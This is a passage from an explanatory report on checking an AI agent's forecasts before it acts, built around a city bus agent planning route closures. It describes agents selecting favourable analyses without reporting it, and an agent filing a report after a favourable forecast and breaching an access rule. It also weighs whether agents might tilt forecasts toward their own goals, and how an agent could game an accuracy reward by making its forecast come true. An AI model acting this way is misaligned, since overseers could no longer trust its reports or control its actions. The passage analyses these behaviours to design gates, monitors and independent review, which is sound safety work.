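The correction also misses some real effects. When the researchers gave the programme a true effect on employment of 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected it 79% of the time, and the corrected test detected it 50% of the time. The corrected test needed 240 more runs for each analysis, and the version with the 5% false-finding rate needed 640. The correction assumes that nobody rewrote the agent's instructions after seeing the results. If a bus operator tries ten prompts and keeps the one that favours closures, replaying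 the agent with that prompt will not reveal the other nine.

Replays are still more informative than asking the agent whether the result influenced its choice of analysis. In another test, a prompt written as if by a pro-immigration think tank asked GPT-6-Luna to lead with the most compelling finding. The agent explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant as when it was not.

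### Whether agents tilt forecasts for ends of their own

In these experiments, the motive came from the prompt, which included a belief, an instruction to support a hypothesis, or a request for something compelling. The agents' analyses often matched it. This shows that people can steer an agent's evaluation, sometimes without meaning to, but not that an agent will bias a forecast to win approval for a plan it favours itself.

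There is some indirect evidence on whether an agent would choose data and methods so that a future action will pass. Models rate an action more leniently when it is presented as their own, and Howe and Carroll found in the experiments described earlier that models can learn to rationalise behaviour that training has rewarded. GPT-6-Luna's failed restraint also shows that an agent can select results without reporting it. But the leniency was towards actions already taken, and GPT-6-Luna was still looking for what the user had requested.

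The economic studies suggest a way to test for such a motive. Fabo's team and Frankel compared evaluators who had different things to gain, because an average bias could come from either intent or honest error. An experimenter could similarly train one copy of an agent with rewards for cutting costs and another with rewards for carrying passengers. Both copies would then evaluate the same route closures from the same records under a neutral prompt, and the experimenter would log every specification they ran. The goals would have to come from training, because writing them into the prompt would only test again whether the agent follows instructions. If the cost-cutting copy reported larger gains from closures, the experimenter could check the log to see whether it had run different analyses or had run the same ones and reported a different result.

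## Using a forecast to advise an agent or to block it

Someone has to decide how much a forecast should constrain the bus agent. The agent could treat the forecast as advice and remain free to close the routes whatever it predicts. Alternatively, the city could block the agent from closing any route until a forecast puts the risk below a fixed limit.

When forecasts are used as advice, the agent proposes an action and decides whether to request a forecast from a world model. If it does, it can then keep the action, change it or request another forecast. When forecasts are used as a gate, a guard outside the agent sends every proposed action to the world model. If the predicted risk is within the limit, the action goes ahead. If not, the guard returns it with an explanation and the agent proposes something else. The guard checks each new proposal from scratch until one passes or the agent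 runs out of attempts.

If the forecast is only advice, an agent about to publish a report that still contains private names might never request it, or might read the warning and publish anyway. A gate would block publication until the names were removed, but only if the world model detected the problem.

### SafePred, a working gate

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for agents that operate computers. In one example, an agent changes a computer's built-in version of Python to make a single project run. The project then works, but system tools that relied on the old version break, and someone may have to reinstall the operating system. A gate that judged only the current screen would probably approve the change, because it fixes the immediate problem.

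SafePred uses a language model to turn written safety documents into a list of rules, and adds a general rule against drifting from the task. When the agent proposes an action, a language model acting as the world model receives the action, the current screen, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. It predicts in words what the screen will show next and how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example by creating a permanent obstacle. It then lists the rules the action would break, and a fixed formula converts the list into a risk score. If the score is over the limit, the agent gets an explanation, revises its plan and tries again. SafePred makes one broad long-term prediction instead of a rollout, whose errors would build up from step to step.

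Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, the agent obeyed the rules in 99% of tasks, up from 87%, and completed 35%, up from 22%. On WASP, where attackers plant instructions in web pages, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and completion from 63.1% to 97.6%. HarmonyGuard, a guard that does not forecast, reached about 93% compliance on both benchmarks, so most of the improvement in compliance on WASP did not require forecasting.

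There is little evidence on delayed harm, which is the main reason to forecast. The reported percentages imply that 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks carried long-term risks, and that the unguarded agent broke a rule in only 3 of them. It also broke a rule in 3 with HarmonyGuard, and in none with SafePred. The results also depended on the choice of world model. With four other models in that role, compliance on OS-Harm was 92% to 94%, and completion was 19% to 24%, about the same as the unguarded agent's 22%.

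A gate that checks every step also has many chances to raise a false alarm. In a test on recorded WASP runs, SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe steps. If false alarms were independent, a task with 20 safe steps would have a 60% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Agents that may consult a simulator

Advice helps only if the agent requests it and interprets it correctly. In the experiments by Qian and colleagues described earlier, models varied widely in how often they used the simulator. On the tasks that required action, Llama-4-Maverick used it at least once in 99.6% of cases, GPT-5 in 21% and the smallest Qwen model in 7%. The researchers also gave two GPT models a prompt that favoured the simulator, but this hardly changed how often the models used it.

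Agents did not succeed more by using the simulator often. Llama-4-Maverick's average success rate fell from 35% without the simulator to 27% with it. GPT-5 used it sparingly, and its success rate at crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole rose from 77% to 89%. Agents failed more often on tasks where they called the simulator more, though this may be partly because they call it more when they are already stuck. Stronger evidence comes from a test that required agents to simulate before acting, in which average success across the models fell on every type of task.

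Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help sort the reasons. In the action tasks, agents often kept replanning in response to simulated results without making progress. In the questions about images, they tended to form one guess and ask the simulator to illustrate it. If the guess was wrong, the simulator produced a plausible picture of the wrong answer, and the agent became more confident. The researchers suggest simulating several competing possibilities and comparing the results. A bus agent could likewise simulate passengers buying cars or walking to another stop, instead of simulating the closure going well.

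Training may help, but the evidence is limited. After training on 531 successful examples, the smallest Qwen model used the simulator more often. Its success rate on the frozen lake rose only from 45% to 48%, and it did not improve on a type of question missing from the training examples.

### Advice and gates compared

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) makes the most direct comparison of advising an agent with blocking it. It tested four models on simulated office work and household tasks. In the main tests, each model forecast the consequences of its own actions. The office safety score falls when an agent breaks rules about tools, data or sharing information, and the completion score gives partial credit for unfinished work. Both run from 0 to 100. Each cell below gives safety first and completion second, and the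 last two rows come from follow-up tests on three of the models.

| Arrangement | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini-3.7-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 / 83.6 | 69.5 / 88.1 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 72.5 / 89.8 |
| Agent may consult | 73.4 / 84.4 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 75.1 / 83.3 |
| Gate | 85.1 / 82.4 | 72.2 / 88.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |
| Gate with inverted forecasts | 90.1 / 13.7 | 100.0 / 4.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | – |
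| Gate with trials in a copy | 84.7 / 78.3 | 82.4 / 89.7 | 73.8 / 78.6 | – |

Advice had no consistent effect on safety. The agents asked for a forecast in 25% to 47% of office tasks, and after asking they changed their proposed action about nine times in ten. But the recorded rate at which they turned an unsafe action into a safe one was only 0% to 20%. For GPT-5.6-Terra it was zero, so its slightly higher safety score with advice may be due to chance. Qwen's safety score ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 in three separate runs without forecasts, which gives an idea of how much scores can vary by chance.

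Some agents treated a favourable forecast as permission. One agent drafted a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing it, because filing could not be undone. The forecast rated the risk as zero, the agent filed the report unchanged, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

The gate raised the safety score of all four models on office work, though Gemini's gain was small and could be due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra and GLM-5.3-Flash became safer but completed less work with the gate. On household tasks, the gate raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed with confirmed safety from 20% to 33%, but lowered it for the other three models, including a drop from 28% to 21% for GLM.

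An agent with a gate also uses many more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Averaged across the models, an office task took about 135,000 tokens without forecasts and 850,000 with a gate, or 6.3 times as many. Household tasks took about three times as many with a gate as without forecasts. A city could easily justify the extra computation for a permanent route closure, but perhaps not for every timetable change.

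### What the forecasts missed

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models' forecasts on recorded tasks, where they could compare each forecast with what the agent did next. Overall accuracy was often high even when the models missed many risks. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are dangerous and a model flags only 2 of them, with no false alarms. Its accuracy is 92%, even though it misses 80% of the dangerous actions. Recall, the share of dangerous actions that the model flags, is therefore the figure that matters for a gate.

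Several models' recall dropped sharply when they had to judge actions beyond the next one, though some recovered at later steps. Their accuracy stayed fairly steady. Recall was often poor when the models received general safety advice or rules from other tasks instead of the rules for the task at hand. The most accurate method also wasn't always the one that caught the most risks. Six actions ahead, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate when it predicted each step in turn, but caught more risks when it judged the sixth action directly.

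To judge a later action, a model has to guess what the agent will do before then, and models are poor at predicting even their own behavior. A gate can partly make up for this by checking each action again just before the agent takes it. That doesn't help if the harm follows from an earlier action that looked safe at the time. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes old logs to free up space, which makes a later audit impossible. The gate could have prevented this only by blocking the deletion, before anyone had asked for the audit.

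Rechecking can even weaken a gate. In one household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the pour and advised the agent to switch off the strip, but the simulated strip had no switch. The agent proposed pouring again, and the same world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7. The gate allowed it although the strip was still live, and the pour failed the safety check.

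Repeated attempts, like a search over many plans, give an agent more chances to benefit from an error. If a gate misses 10% of dangerous proposals and its errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five such proposals gets through. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this chance, as does a rule that the gate may not lower its estimate of a risk unless something relevant has changed.

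### Why an inverted forecast still looked safe

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the content of the forecasts mattered. In four tests, they removed, damaged or replaced the explanation the gate gave the agent but kept its verdict on whether the action was risky. When Qwen received irrelevant text instead of an explanation, its safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Qwen therefore didn't need the explanations to stay safe, but they helped it find another way to do the work. Because the verdicts stayed the same, these tests don't show that the gate would work equally well with worthless forecasts.

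A fifth test inverted the verdicts, so that the gate blocked actions judged safe and allowed those judged risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, and its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. Most steps in an office task are harmless, so an inverted gate stops most of the work and leaves the agent few chances to break rules.

Part of a gate's safety gain can therefore come from obstruction. The normal gate did more than obstruct, since Qwen gained 8 points of safety and lost only about 1 point of completion. But a safety score alone can't distinguish a gate that detects danger from one that merely obstructs the agent. A useful comparison would be a gate that blocks equally often but at random. If agents are safer with the real gate and finish as much work, the extra safety comes from its forecasts.

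The researchers also replaced the forecasts with the actual results of running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. Gemini's safety score rose by 10 points compared with the normal gate, and it completed slightly more work, so poor forecasts had probably been hurting its performance. Qwen and GLM were no safer. Even the exact result of one action does not account for everything the agent does afterwards.

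### A forecaster without goals

In most of these tests, the model that proposed an action also judged its risk. Some researchers want a separate system with no goals of its own to judge the risk instead. One such proposal is Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme that David Dalrymple and others set out in 2024. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes its three parts. A world model predicts what an action would do, a safety specification defines which states of the world are unacceptable, and a verifier checks whether the action would violate the specification. The aim is a quantitative guarantee, like those engineers give for other safety-critical systems.

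Bengio and colleagues worked out a possible verifier. Several theories of the world may fit the data, and nobody knows which is right. The verifier therefore keeps every plausible theory and uses the one that predicts the most harm:

P(harm | action, true theory) ≤ max P(harm | action, theory), over all plausible theories

A theory counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior probability of itself and every more probable theory. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the inequality holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

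Suppose the city began by considering the three rules for lost trips equally likely, and after some data the proportional rule has a probability of 0.6, the square rule 0.3 and the cube rule 0.1. Harm means losing more than 800,000 trips, and its probability is 1%, 5% and 60% under the three rules. The weighted average is 8.1%, so a gate that used the average with a limit of 10% would allow the cut. The cautious verifier would use the cube rule's 60% and block it. To be 95% sure that the inequality holds, the city needs an α below 0.05 × ⅓, or about 0.017, which keeps the cube rule under consideration. Excluding that rule would require an α above 0.1, and the guarantee would then hold with a probability of less than 70%.

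The guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the list. If all three rules leave out the passengers who will buy cars, the highest of the three estimates may still be too low. The verifier also needs data about harm and the right probability for every theory. No computer can calculate those probabilities when the theories describe a whole city.

A cautious guard can also make an agent less useful. Bengio and colleagues tested the method with 1,024 theories about the rewards in a game with ten possible actions, where too high a reward caused an explosion. With that many equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guard rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With a moderate α, it did about as well as with a guard that used the average. The game also shows why limiting the risk of each action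 does not limit the total risk. If an agent takes 25 actions that each carry a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

The method can guard against tampering with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, a theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts only recorded harm fit the data equally well. A cautious enough verifier keeps both theories, so it can block the first action that would corrupt the records. For example, if the city counts complaints as evidence of harm, the verifier could stop a bus agent from making complaints harder to file.

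*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a complete system along these lines, called Scientist AI. It would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing any goal in the world. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes various harms, and block the action if that chance was too high. To stop its forecasts from influencing events, users could ask it what would happen in a world where it did not exist. Its designers expect it to become safer with more computing power, which would bring it closer to the single best solution to its training objective. That guarantee holds only in the limit, which no real system would reach.

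A forecaster like this would not be evaluating its own plan and would gain nothing from approval. It would still have to extrapolate beyond the city's records, and someone would still have to define harm. Because it would predict what happens in a world without it, its forecasts could also be wrong in the real world, for example if passengers read one and bought cars early.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that if a guard must be as intelligent as the agent it checks, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. A possible answer is that the agent does work that a system built only to answer questions does not. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it the results, so keeping the two separate also depends on security and law.

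The guardrails researchers had built by late 2026 are more modest. SafePred combines a language model that predicts, a list of written rules, and a risk limit, which roughly correspond to the three parts of Guaranteed Safe AI. But SafePred offers no guarantee, because its language model can be wrong by an unknown amount. Zhao and colleagues list several other guardrails from 2026. SeerGuard predicts the next screen on a phone, SafeMCP looks ahead and removes risky tools, and JANUS trains its forecasts according to how much they improve the final safety judgement.

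### How much a second model adds

A separate forecaster helps only if it catches dangerous actions that the agent misses. Suppose the agent's model and a second model each miss 20% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, both models miss the same 4% of dangerous actions. If the second model misses half of the actions that the first one misses, that share rises to 10%, and if they miss exactly the same actions, it is 20%.

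Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

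When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them. It also marked down more accurate models for correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A weak model that checks a stronger agent's decisions may therefore block good ones as well as approve bad ones.

The same problem limits what a city gains by averaging forecasts. If n models make errors of typical size σ, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

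σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) measured ρ, the correlation between errors, for rough estimates of quantities, which resemble a forecast of lost trips. It was about 0.91 for repeated answers from one small model and 0.59 for answers from different ones. At 0.59, averaging two models' answers reduces the typical error by 11%, and averaging more can reduce it by at most 23%. Averaging repeated answers from one model can reduce it by at most about 5%.

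Forecasts of events show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure exaggerates their shared faults. If two good forecasters separately give an event a 20% chance and it happens, both are off by 80 points in the same direction, although neither made a mistake. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared fault.

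Some pairs of models share much less. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 among eight models on 62 tasks, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. In Spiro's forecasts, the correlation for the same pair was 0.74. The studies used different tasks and measures, so a city has to test how independent two models are on the kind of decision it wants them to check, rather than look it up.

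A second model can help in practice. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by the same model in new conversations found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But that was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

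Song's audit also weakens the case for relying on reviews in a new conversation, which *Cross-Context Review* had supported. After Song excluded one run of doubtful origin, these reviews scored only 1.5 percentage points higher than reviews in the original conversation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The comparison of gates is another reason not to assume that a different company's model makes a better guard. The gate raised Qwen's safety score by 8.3 points when Qwen forecast the risks of its own actions, but by only 2.7 points when Gemini made the forecasts and 3.7 when DeepSeek did.

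Before choosing a guard, a city can measure how often both models miss the same faults. It could insert known faults into old bus plans, such as a double-counted saving or a missing group of passengers, and have both models review them. The faults that both miss show how much of the agent's error the second model would also miss.

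## Checking forecasts against what happened

Planting faults in old plans measures how well a reviewer finds known kinds of mistakes. Comparing forecasts with results can also reveal mistakes nobody had thought of, such as leaving out the passengers who buy cars.

The agent has to write down its forecast before it acts, because almost any result can look expected afterwards. The forecast also has to be specific enough to be wrong. "Ridership will fall somewhat" fits a loss of 10,000 trips or a million. The city can use its ticket machine records to check a forecast like "there is an 80% chance that the network will carry 9.6 to 9.8 million trips in the 12 months after the closure."

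Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), publishes its reasoning partly to discipline itself. According to its *Forecast evaluation report October 2016*, forecasters who know they will have to justify a forecast in detail make only the judgements they are willing to defend. This works on people who care about their reputation, but an agent's record makes a difference only if its developer uses it to train the agent, or if the city uses it to decide how much to rely on the next forecast.

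### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If an agent gives each of 50 plans an 80% chance of success, about 40 should succeed. The Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far the stated probabilities were from the results:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

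Suppose four agents judge the same 100 timetable changes, 60 of which meet their targets. Three of the agents can tell 50 promising changes from 50 doubtful ones, and differ only in the probabilities they state. The fourth gives every change the same probability.

| Agent | Promising changes (40 of 50 succeed) | Doubtful changes (20 of 50 succeed) | Average calibration gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
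| Calibrated | 80% | 40% | 0 points | 0.20 |
| Cautious | 70% | 50% | 10 points | 0.21 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 85% | 30 points | 0.31 |
| Same answer every time | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0.24 |

For a group of plans that all get the same probability p, and of which a share q succeed, the Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for poor calibration. It is smallest when p equals q, so an agent can't improve its expected score by stating a probability it doesn't believe. Because the error is squared, the overconfident agent's 45-point error on doubtful changes adds about 20 times as much to the penalty as the cautious agent's 10-point error. The second term shrinks only if the agent gets better at telling good plans from bad ones.

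If the city approves every change with a forecast chance of success of at least 75%, it approves 50 of the calibrated agent's changes, of which 10 fail. It approves none of the cautious agent's changes and all 100 of the overconfident agent's, of which 40 fail. With enough past results, a reviewer can correct the overconfident agent's forecasts by reading 95% as 80% and 85% as 40%. This kind of correction wouldn't help with the fourth agent, which is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which changes will fail.

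### What economic forecasters learned from their errors

Since 2003, the IMF has required a review of every unusually large loan, according to its *Public Information Notice* (2013). One of these loans was part of a €110 billion rescue that the IMF and euro-area governments agreed for Greece in May 2010, in return for deep budget cuts and economic reforms. The IMF's *Greece* (2013) compares the forecasts behind the rescue with the results. The IMF had expected output to fall by 5.5% between 2009 and 2012, but it fell by 17%. It had expected unemployment of 15% in 2012, but the rate reached 25%.

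The IMF had assumed a fiscal multiplier of 0.5, which was too low, the same error that Blanchard and Leigh found across Europe. Later versions of the Greek programme doubled the multiplier. The evaluators also pointed to stalled reforms, political turmoil, and talk of Greece leaving the euro. In May 2010, the IMF forecast that output would fall by 2.6% in 2011, and private forecasters predicted a fall of 1.6% on average. Output actually fell by 7.1%. Matching other forecasters is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is good enough to act on.

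One weakness in the growth assumptions was visible in 2010. The programme assumed that growth would return in 2012, yet projected that by 2013 Greece would gain only about 3% in competitiveness, out of the 20% to 30% it needed. Some IMF directors still thought the assumptions looked too optimistic only in hindsight. A gloomier forecast would have put the loan in doubt, because the IMF required its central forecast to show that Greece could sustain its debt. IMF staff largely kept their original growth forecasts until December 2011, 19 months into the programme. A city could avoid that delay by deciding in advance how large an error will make it stop and re-evaluate a plan.

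Parliament requires the OBR to review its forecasts every year. The OBR's *Do you check how well your forecasts have performed?* explains that it separates errors caused by revised data, later government decisions, unexpected economic developments and other factors. In March 2024 it forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in 2024–25, but the government borrowed £152 billion, according to the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026). Part of the gap came from spending the government announced that autumn. The OBR bases its forecasts on stated policy, so it would be unfair to count that part as a forecasting mistake.

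A forecaster that sorts its own errors by cause can still blame too many of them on events. Errors that keep going in the same direction are harder to blame on events. *The Missing Link*, from the British research institute NIESR, finds that the OBR and most other forecasters have persistently overestimated productivity growth since 2010, largely because they expected it to return to its average rate. Such a run of errors suggests that the assumption is wrong rather than that the forecasters were unlucky.

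A correct total can also hide large errors. In July 2020 the OBR published a scenario for the next five years that came close to actual borrowing in 2024–25. Government spending was £216 billion higher than in the scenario and revenue £180 billion higher, so the two errors mostly cancelled out. Leaving out customs duties, the US Congressional Budget Office's January 2025 forecast of that year's deficit was wrong by only $13 billion, although revenue was $89 billion and spending $102 billion above the forecast (CBO 2026). If the bus agent forecasts a gain of $2.5 million and the city gets it, the city should still check the parts, because savings of $5.5 million and a loss of 600,000 trips would give the same total.

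Past errors also show how wide a margin to put around the next forecast. The CBO's deficit forecasts for the coming budget year have been off by an average of 1.1% of national output. According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*, the OBR's record since 2010 is similar to that of outside forecasters, and its forecasts of output and borrowing have typically been more accurate than the Treasury's earlier ones.

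Some reviews have led forecasters to change their methods. The OBR underestimated how far the 2022 rise in energy prices would spread to wages and other prices. It has since changed its assumption about this effect and some of the equations it uses to forecast inflation.

In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared cost estimates made before 28 regulations took effect with estimates made afterwards. The earlier estimate of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. But estimates of unit cost, such as the cost per tonne of pollution removed, were too low about as often as too high for rules from the two main US agencies in the sample, which regulate the environment and workplace safety. Total costs were often lower than expected because the rules achieved less than expected, so the forecasts may have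 overstated the benefits too. The sample includes only rules that someone had studied afterwards, and these may not be typical.

### Agents that predict their own results

An agent can generate a record of forecasts and outcomes much faster than a government can, and its developer can train it on the results. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trained a small language model this way on household tasks in a text-based world. After each action, the model stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. The reward for each forecast was 1 minus its Brier score, or 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated probability and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

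Before training, the model's average confidence was 47.5%, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. Across the four versions of training that the paper tested, the average calibration gap fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, and the Brier score fell from 0.25 to between 0.04 and 0.05. Most of this improvement was possible without distinguishing one attempt from another, because a constant confidence of 5.7% would also have scored about 0.05.

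The steps where the model was most confident provide better evidence. Among the first three steps of each attempt, the 10% with the highest stated confidence led to success 49% of the time before training and 56% to 66% afterwards. After training, the model was better at recognising, from the first step, which tasks it would fail. It was not detectably better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, although there was some sign of this improvement early in attempts in a second text-based world.

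A bus agent with the same limitation might learn that route closures usually go worse than it expects, without learning which of ten closures to choose. The city could use the agent's forecasts to decide which kinds of plan need more scrutiny, but not to choose between plans of the same kind.

An agent can use its failed predictions to correct its beliefs about the world, without training the model. In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built an agent that predicts the result of each action and compares the prediction with what happens. If the two differ, the agent proposes a rule of the form "under condition C, action A leads to result Y". It may then test the rule with an experiment, deciding beforehand which results would count for and against it.

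A surprise can suggest a rule, but the agent relies on the rule only after it has held in separate episodes, with different objects and in independent tests. If the rule later fails, the agent narrows it or stops using it. In one task, an agent without learned rules tried to cool a mug while standing across the room from the fridge. Nothing happened, and the agent had not finished the task when it reached the limit of 50 decisions. EvoBelief had learned from handling bread and lettuce that it had to stand at the open fridge, and it finished in ten decisions.

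Learned rules raised EvoBelief's success rate on household tasks from 43% to 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 45% to 76% with GPT-5.4. The system also recovered when the world changed without warning. Halfway through one series of puzzles, the researchers switched which key opened a door. EvoBelief solved 78% of the puzzles before the switch and 82% after it, while the version without learned rules solved at most 2% in either half.

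In these worlds, a wrong prediction usually wastes a few moves. Wang and colleagues note that real settings would need statistical tests to account for chance, and risk limits or human approval for costly or irreversible experiments.

### Plans and baselines that nobody observes

The city sees results only for the plans it carries out. If the agent gives 50 plans a 30% chance of success each and the city rejects them all, nobody will find out whether 15 or 40 of them would have worked. Because of the optimizer's curse, the agent's forecasts for approved plans will also look too optimistic, even if its forecasts for all plans are right on average. The city could learn more by carrying out a few randomly chosen plans that narrowly missed approval, provided they are cheap and easy to reverse.

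Even for plans that go ahead, nobody observes what would have happened without them, so a forecast can match the final count and still misjudge the plan's effect. Suppose the bus agent forecasts 10.0 million trips without the cut and 9.7 million with it, and the city then counts exactly 9.7 million. If rising petrol prices would have brought ridership to 10.6 million without the cut, then the cut reduced ridership by 900,000 trips rather than the forecast 300,000, and the plan lost $0.5 million.

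The OBR faced this problem after the British government announced a large increase in spending in October 2024. It forecast 2.0% growth for 2025, but actual growth was 1.4%. The shortfall was about as large as the boost the OBR had expected from the budget's effect on demand. The budget may have added almost nothing, or it may have added the full 0.6 points to an economy that would otherwise have grown by 0.8%. The OBR thinks it unlikely that it underestimated the boost, but says the "lack of a counterfactual" makes it very difficult to be definitive. The IMF's evaluators similarly argued that Greece's recession would probably have been even deeper if it had defaulted in 2010, which may well be right but can't be confirmed from the programme's record.

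The comparison with unchanged routes described earlier can also estimate the baseline, but only if the closures don't affect those routes, for example by shifting passengers onto them.

### How many successes are enough

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If an agent causes a serious failure with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when

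p ≈ 3/n

If the agent completes n trials without a failure, the city can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. After 100 such trials, that limit is 3%. To get the limit down to 1 in 10,000, the agent needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if it fails once.

No city will ever close 30,000 sets of routes, but a software agent could quickly complete that many routine actions. Those actions may not be independent trials, however. If they consist of 300 situations repeated 100 times each, and every repetition of a situation ends the same way, they provide only as much evidence as 300 trials. Even with no failures, that supports only a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. Trials run in a simulator can also all share the simulator's mistakes. A new version of the agent may fail where the old one did not, so its developer can't simply combine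 the two versions' records.

A good record on routine actions may not carry over to rare, large ones. Suppose an agent has a Brier score of 0.05 on 990 small timetable changes and 0.60 on 10 route closures. Its overall score is still below 0.06, although its forecasts for closures are worse than saying 50% every time. The city should score large decisions separately, even if it has too few of them for a reliable estimate. Economic forecasters face the same difficulty. In March 2020, just before the pandemic, the OBR underestimated borrowing for the coming year by £258.0 billion, which it later described as its largest error in absolute terms. Its errors in calmer years gave little indication that it could be so far off.

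### When an agent can make its forecast come true

Unlike a weather forecaster, an agent can influence the events it forecasts. A forecast can affect the outcome without any intent, which is called performative prediction, but rewarding accuracy gives the agent a reason to make its forecasts come true. Suppose the bus agent forecasts a loss of 300,000 trips and, near the end of the year, sees that the network will lose only 200,000. It could improve its accuracy score by cancelling more buses.

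The agent could also choose plans because they are easy to predict. Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, trained an agent to design molecules and to forecast each one's properties before a computer program scored it. The reward for each molecule was

(1 − α) × result + α × accuracy of the forecast

where α sets how much accuracy counts. The agent found slightly better molecules than six other methods within the same limit of 3,000 tests, although its lead over the closest one was small compared with the variation in results. But suppose a bus agent had the same reward, with α at 0.5. A plan with a result of 0.8 and a forecast accuracy of 0.5 would earn 0.65, while a worse plan with a result of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.9 would earn 0.75.

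The city can reduce this incentive by choosing the plan itself and asking the agent only for the forecast. It can also test the agent on events the agent doesn't control, such as ridership in another city. Forecasting those events well would show some skill at prediction, but it wouldn't show that the agent can predict the effects of its own actions.

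## What independent review requires

An agent can choose favourable assumptions, select among its analyses and even influence the outcome to match its forecast, so someone else has to examine an important plan before the agent carries it out. This helps only if the reviewer can find the faults. Suppose the city gives its reviewer a two-page summary of the route closures, with the baseline, the forecast of 300,000 lost trips and the gain of $2.5 million. The arithmetic is right, so the reviewer approves the plan, unaware that seven other defensible analyses gave lower figures.

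The failures described so far suggest what the reviewer was missing.

| What the reviewer needs | What can go wrong without it | How it helps with the bus plan |
|---|---|---|
| A say over the baseline and the values | The evaluator picks the ones that favour the plan | The reviewer asks whether smaller buses would have saved $3.0 million anyway |
| The model, the data and every discarded run | A lucky or selected result looks like an ordinary one | The log shows that the agent scored 100 plans, or analysed one plan in eight ways |
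| The means to rerun the forecast | The result rests on an assumption that the data do not settle | The reviewer tries the cube rule for lost trips and gets a loss |
| Nothing to gain from approval | The reviewer makes the same convenient choices as the evaluator | The reviewer works for neither the bus operator nor the agent's developer |
| Power to stop the action | The operator goes ahead whatever the reviewer finds | The routes stay open until the agent answers the objections |

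Reviewers should have a say over the values without imposing their own. If the council has fixed the value of a trip at $5, the reviewer checks that the agent used that figure and reports how much the verdict depends on it. The reviewer can also use the log of discarded runs to calculate how unusual the reported analysis is, for example with the m-value. Reviewers of budgets, climate costs, bank loans and AI models have rarely had everything in the table, and their experience shows what goes wrong when each item is missing.

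### Independent budget forecasts

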